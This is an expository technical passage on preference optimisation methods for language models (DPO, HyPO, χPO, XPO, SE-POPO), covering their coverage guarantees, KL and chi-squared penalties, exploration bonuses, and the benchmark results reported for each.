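Song and colleagues prove with a three-response example that global coverage is also necessary for DPO. Suppose the responses are the three delivery routes, the reference takes each of the first two half the time and never takes the third, and $\kappa = 1$. The ideal policy takes the first route 40% of the time and the second 60%. DPO expresses its reward estimates through the policy's probabilities, so if both estimates are too low by 0.1, the two probabilities drop to 36% and 54%. The remaining 10% can go to the third route. Because the reference never takes that route, the KL penalty would then be infinite, even though the reward estimates were off by only 0.1.

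A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference took the third route once in $10^{12}$ trips, the KL divergence would be about 2.3, compared with 0.02 for the ideal policy.

Online training avoids this because it computes the penalty on responses from the current policy, so the penalty increases as soon as the policy starts taking the third route. The DPO loss contains only logged responses. The argument holds only if the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the final policy is at most $2R'/\kappa$. Online training would also fail if the reward model could give the third route an unlimited score.

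Keeping a policy close to the reference in KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than it seems. With a KL divergence below 1, the policy can still produce, 10% of the time, a response that the reference produces once in 220,000 tries.

### Hybrid preference optimisation

Song and colleagues add the missing penalty to DPO and call the result hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each update takes a batch of old comparisons for the DPO loss and a batch of new, unlabelled responses from the current policy for the KL term:

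$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This requires no reward model and no extra labels, but the policy has to generate text during training.

One experiment tested HyPO and DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per method. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO won 44.4%. With 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO won 46.4% and DPO won 42.2%, with a spread of about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those of PPO, the standard online method, in earlier work.

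On general chat, HyPO's gain over DPO came partly from avoiding most of a drop that DPO caused. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to compare responses and corrects for their length, HyPO scored 30.7%, DPO 28.4% and the starting model 26.0%.

The theorem does not explain these gains. On the summaries, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. A divergence of 27 means that the average logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 27, so for some responses the ratio is at least $e^{27}$, or about 500 billion. The coverage coefficient must be at least that large, which makes the bound too loose to be informative about the trained policy.

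### When both responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses, so some responses outside the data become more likely. Song and colleagues show that this can be correct. In their example, three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. Suppose raters compare only the first two, and their preferences imply that the second has a reward 1.0 higher. With $\kappa = 1$, DPO then gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared responses lose probability to the third, which is the best if reward is linear in the features.

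*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with four responses to show that the same extrapolation can go wrong. In the version below, the learner has 100 comparisons and knows that one of two reward functions is true. The functions differ only on B and C, which the reference rarely gives. There is a 13% chance that neither response appears in the data, in which case the labels can't distinguish the two functions. The table shows what happens with $\kappa = 0.1$ if the learner then picks the wrong function. The last column shows the paper's own method, χPO.

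| Response | True reward | Wrong reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |

DPO gives the worthless response C most of the time and earns 0.20 on average. χPO earns 0.47, nearly as much as always giving A. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.2 would bring DPO to 0.42, but the stronger penalty also limits how much DPO can improve when the reward estimate is right. The difference grows with more data. In this example, DPO has to keep $\kappa$ above roughly $1/(2\ln n)$ for $n$ comparisons, while χPO can lower it to about $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 comparisons, those values are 0.054 and 0.01.

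### Chi-squared preference optimisation

χPO, short for chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one function in the DPO loss. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO represents the reward of a response as $\kappa \log z$, plus a constant that cancels. χPO represents it as

$$\kappa\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\phi(z^+) - \phi(z^-)]\big)$ over the comparisons. It also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to at most twice the range of rewards in either direction.

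The extra $z$ comes from replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio

$$C_\chi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is an averaged version of the concentrability coefficient. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, and then we can no longer recover the reward from the policy.

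To see why the penalty acts as pessimism, let $\varepsilon(y)$ be the error of the estimated reward on response $y$, and $e$ its mean square under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\varepsilon| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\varepsilon|\right] \le \sqrt{C_\chi(\pi)\,e} \;\le\; \kappa\,C_\chi(\pi) + \frac{e}{4\kappa}.$$

If the learner subtracts $\kappa\,C_\chi(\pi)$ from a policy's estimated reward, the result exceeds the true reward by at most $e/4\kappa$ for any policy. Maximising this quantity therefore means choosing a policy by a lower bound on its true reward, as the pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues does with an explicit search over reward functions. The KL penalty can't provide this bound because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio, while the possible error grows with the ratio itself. If rewards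 span a range of $10\kappa$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about nine times.

The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. For a suitable $\kappa$, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall against any target policy $\pi^*$ is at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\chi(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

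with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the range of rewards, $V$ limits the rewards that the policies can represent, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The right $\kappa$ depends on how well the data covers the target, which nobody knows beforehand. A default value works for all targets at once, but it puts $C_\chi$ in the bound in place of its square root. For a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, that means 100 times as many comparisons.

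Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the same kind of Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates over three runs.

| $\kappa$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates bad settings far better. But the same $\kappa$ is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the fairest comparison is between the best result of each. That difference is 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. Someone who can tune DPO on a reliable test gains little here, and someone who can't gains a lot.

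The single-policy guarantee also depends on a reward function explaining the raters' preferences. Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no reward function fits these preferences. One can still look for the policy whose worst win rate against any rival is highest. But Huang and colleagues prove that data covering only this policy is not enough, because the learner also needs to know how the policy does against rivals, which may be missing from the data.

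### Flipped and private labels

χPO addresses missing responses, not wrong labels, but its loss is still a Bradley–Terry loss, so one can combine it with the flip correction of Chowdhury and colleagues. Privacy is a natural use. A system can protect raters by flipping each answer with a fixed probability before storing it, so that no single record reveals what anyone said. The flip rate is then known exactly, as the correction requires. A rate of 25% would take about four times as many comparisons. χPO's clipping should help too, because the corrected loss can otherwise fall without limit in a flexible network.

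Labels that an adversary has changed are a harder problem because they can leave an error $e$ in the reward that more data doesn't remove. The inequality above multiplies $\sqrt{e}$ by $\sqrt{C_\chi}$, which is a factor of ten for a response the reference policy gives 1% of the time. A stronger penalty keeps the learned policy away from such responses, but it also misses the good ones. The main experiments with χPO added no label flips, so these points rest only on the formulas.

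### Searching for responses the model rarely gives

If raters can answer new questions, the learner can look for better responses instead of avoiding unfamiliar ones. The simplest method, online DPO, samples two responses from the current policy, has a rater pick the better one, retrains the policy and repeats. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large batches. Xie and colleagues call the exploration in both methods passive because new responses appear only by chance.

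Finding a good response by chance can take a very long time. Suppose a prompt has a common response worth 0 and a rare one worth 1, which the reference policy gives once in 100 million samples. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the ideal policy gives the rare response 83% of the time, because $10^{-8} \times e^{1/0.05}$ is about 4.9. But 100,000 samples from the reference policy have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Until it appears, raters see pairs of identical responses and the policy learns nothing.

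Xie and colleagues prove more generally that online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\kappa)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\kappa = 0.01$ but only six for $\kappa = 0.05$, so the theorem itself matters mainly when the penalty is weak.

Their algorithm, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), makes two changes. It pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference, $\tilde y$, and it adds a bonus to the DPO loss:

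$$\min_\pi \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i).$$

The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference already gives, so that probability has to go to others. It is a form of optimism. For the ideal policy, the best achievable value at a prompt, counting the penalty, satisfies

$$V^*(x) = r(x,\tilde y) - \kappa\log\frac{\pi^*(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}.$$

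For a fixed reward of $\tilde y$, a lower probability of $\tilde y$ implies a higher $V^*$. Among policies that fit the raters' answers about equally well, the bonus therefore favours the one that implies the most valuable alternative to $\tilde y$. Raters then see that response and can confirm or correct its estimated value.

The guarantee replaces coverage by the reference with coverability, which is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide:

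$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi,\,\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

In the example with the rare response, the reference's coefficient is 100 million, but a dataset with both responses in equal number has a coefficient of 2. After $T$ rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't show how large $C_{\text{cov}}$ is for a real language model. It could approach the number of possible responses unless the policies under consideration have a lot in common. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum at every round, and Xie and colleagues expect that to get harder as $\kappa$ shrinks.

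### Large gaps in reward

The factor $e^{2R}$ means that the required number of rounds grows like $e^{4R}$, which is about 500 million for $R = 5$. As in the offline bounds, this happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Suppose a rater has $\beta = 1$ and two responses lead a poor opponent by 8 and by 9. They beat that opponent 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, but in a direct comparison the better one wins 73% of the time. One comparison at a gap of 1 gives almost 600 times as much information about the size of the gap as one at a gap of 8.

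*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the opponent has to improve along with the policy. In each stage of its algorithm, SE-POPO, the opponent is fixed and the learner looks for a policy that beats it as often as the best policy would, using a bonus based on the predicted win rate instead of the reward. The best policy nearly always beats a poor opponent, so the new policy must also win most of the time, which requires a clearly higher reward than the opponent's. This policy then becomes the next opponent. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is good enough for win rates to distinguish the remaining candidates.

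The number of comparisons for a shortfall of at most $x$ then grows as

$$\frac{d\,R^7}{x^2},$$

where the main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Xie and colleagues had described exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, and this result shows that careful choice of opponents avoids it. For $R = 10$, though, $R^7$ is ten million, so the new bound is still far from the tens of thousands of labels in actual experiments.

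In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained policies with iterative DPO and varied only the opponent. After three rounds, the policy that had compared its own responses with each other beat the starting model 91% of the time, and the policy that had always faced the starting model beat it 89% of the time. Their average rewards differed more, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The paper's table reverses these two values, presumably by mistake, since that contradicts its text and main results.) This fits the theory, since an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about how to improve further.

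### Exploration based on past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes such bonuses for relying on expectations over the current policy, when training in practice relies mostly on comparisons collected earlier. Its method, DEPO, computes the bonus from those earlier comparisons. It represents responses as vectors and encourages the policy to move in directions that past comparisons have barely tested, much as the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues does with known features. The paper reports improvements over strong online methods on several benchmarks.

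Posterior sampling is also possible with language models if the reward model can represent its uncertainty. One could train several reward networks, have the language model write 100 candidate responses, and ask the rater to compare the candidates that two randomly chosen networks score highest. This takes little compute because it does not update the language model, and Xie and colleagues note that the exploration method of Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) does not update it. But the learner can choose only among responses the language model already writes. A response that turns up once in 100 million tries has a one-in-a-million chance of being among 100 candidates, however well the reward networks represent their uncertainty.

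### How many labels exploration saves

XPO and SE-POPO were each tested by training a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with another model of about the same size acting as the rater. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same number of labels. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Test | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 27.3% | 29.4% | not tested |
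| Chen and colleagues | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

Two teams found almost the same advantage for XPO, about two points. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a training run can shift such scores by three to four points, so neither test is enough by itself to establish the gain. When Chen and colleagues tested the methods on MT-Bench, XPO scored 8.21, slightly below iterative DPO at 8.28, and SE-POPO scored higher than both at 8.39.

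The abstract of the XPO paper calls the method more sample-efficient, and the paper supports this by comparing XPO with a published model that used four times as many responses. XPO scored lower than that model on AlpacaEval 2 (29.4% to 31.7%) but higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts (27.2 to 23.1). Iterative DPO without an exploration bonus used as few responses as XPO and also beat the published model on Arena-Hard, scoring 24.9, so most of the saving in responses can't come from exploration.

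The win rates after each round in Chen and colleagues' test give a better estimate of how many labels SE-POPO saves. On new prompts of the same kind as in training, SE-POPO reached 68.2% after two rounds and 73.3% after three, while iterative DPO reached 72.4% after three. If progress within a round is steady and every round uses the same number of labels, SE-POPO matched DPO's final score after 2.8 rounds, with about 6% fewer labels. The same calculation gives about 11% fewer on the AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the same model. The theory describes cases in which passive exploration needs exponentially more labels, but these tests show nothing like that. This may be because few of the excellent responses to ordinary chat prompts are ones the starting model almost never gives.

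Exploration also made responses longer, because a bonus that lowers the probability of familiar text favours long text. On AlpacaEval 2, responses averaged a length of 2,257 for iterative DPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues suspect that the full version of their bonus would counteract this, but that version was too slow to run.

### A rater that never hesitates

Neither test had people label responses produced by exploration. A model used as a rater gives the same pair the same score every time, so its labels don't vary because of fatigue or disagreement between raters, as human labels do. If it always picks the higher-scoring response, its $\beta$ is infinite.

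Using a perfectly consistent scoring model as the rater helps SE-POPO in particular. As SE-POPO's opponents improve, the gaps in reward shrink, and settling a gap of 0.2 already takes about 270 independent answers from a person with $\beta = 1$, but only one from a scoring model. Close comparisons do have an advantage under the Bradley–Terry model, but experiments with a perfectly consistent rater leave out most of the answers that people would have to give to obtain it.

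The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of rater. In two of the three kinds of test by Chen and colleagues, the model that labelled the training data also judged the results. They argue that in practice the same people would label the data and evaluate the system, and they consider public benchmarks with a different judge less informative. Their argument works if the aim is to satisfy that rater, but if the rater stands in for what people want, the test measures only regret under the rater's own weights $\vartheta$. By the earlier warm-start calculation, for a rater with $\lambda = 2$, only 80% of an improvement under those weights carries over to the true reward.

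Exploration could make this worse. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has a coverage problem of its own. Its scores are least reliable on unusual responses, and the exploration bonus steers the policy towards them. A person can read a strange response and see that it is nonsense, but a reward model may still score it highly.

The public benchmarks give some evidence that the gains are not limited to the training rater's judgments. SE-POPO led iterative DPO by four points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, and by only one point when the training rater was the judge. But both judges are language models and may favor the same kinds of answers. SE-POPO's 8-billion-parameter model also scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.3% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3, which suggests that the benchmark measures answering style more than overall ability.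 On nine academic tests, SE-POPO was best in four, iterative DPO in three and XPO in two.

Human labels would be expensive at this scale. Xie and colleagues used three sets of 20,000 prompts, so at one minute per comparison, labeling a single training run would take a person 1,000 hours. A smaller study could check the main worry if people relabeled a few hundred pairs produced by exploration and a few hundred from iterative DPO. If people agreed with the model rater much less often on the exploratory pairs, the reported gains would overstate what exploration achieves with human raters.
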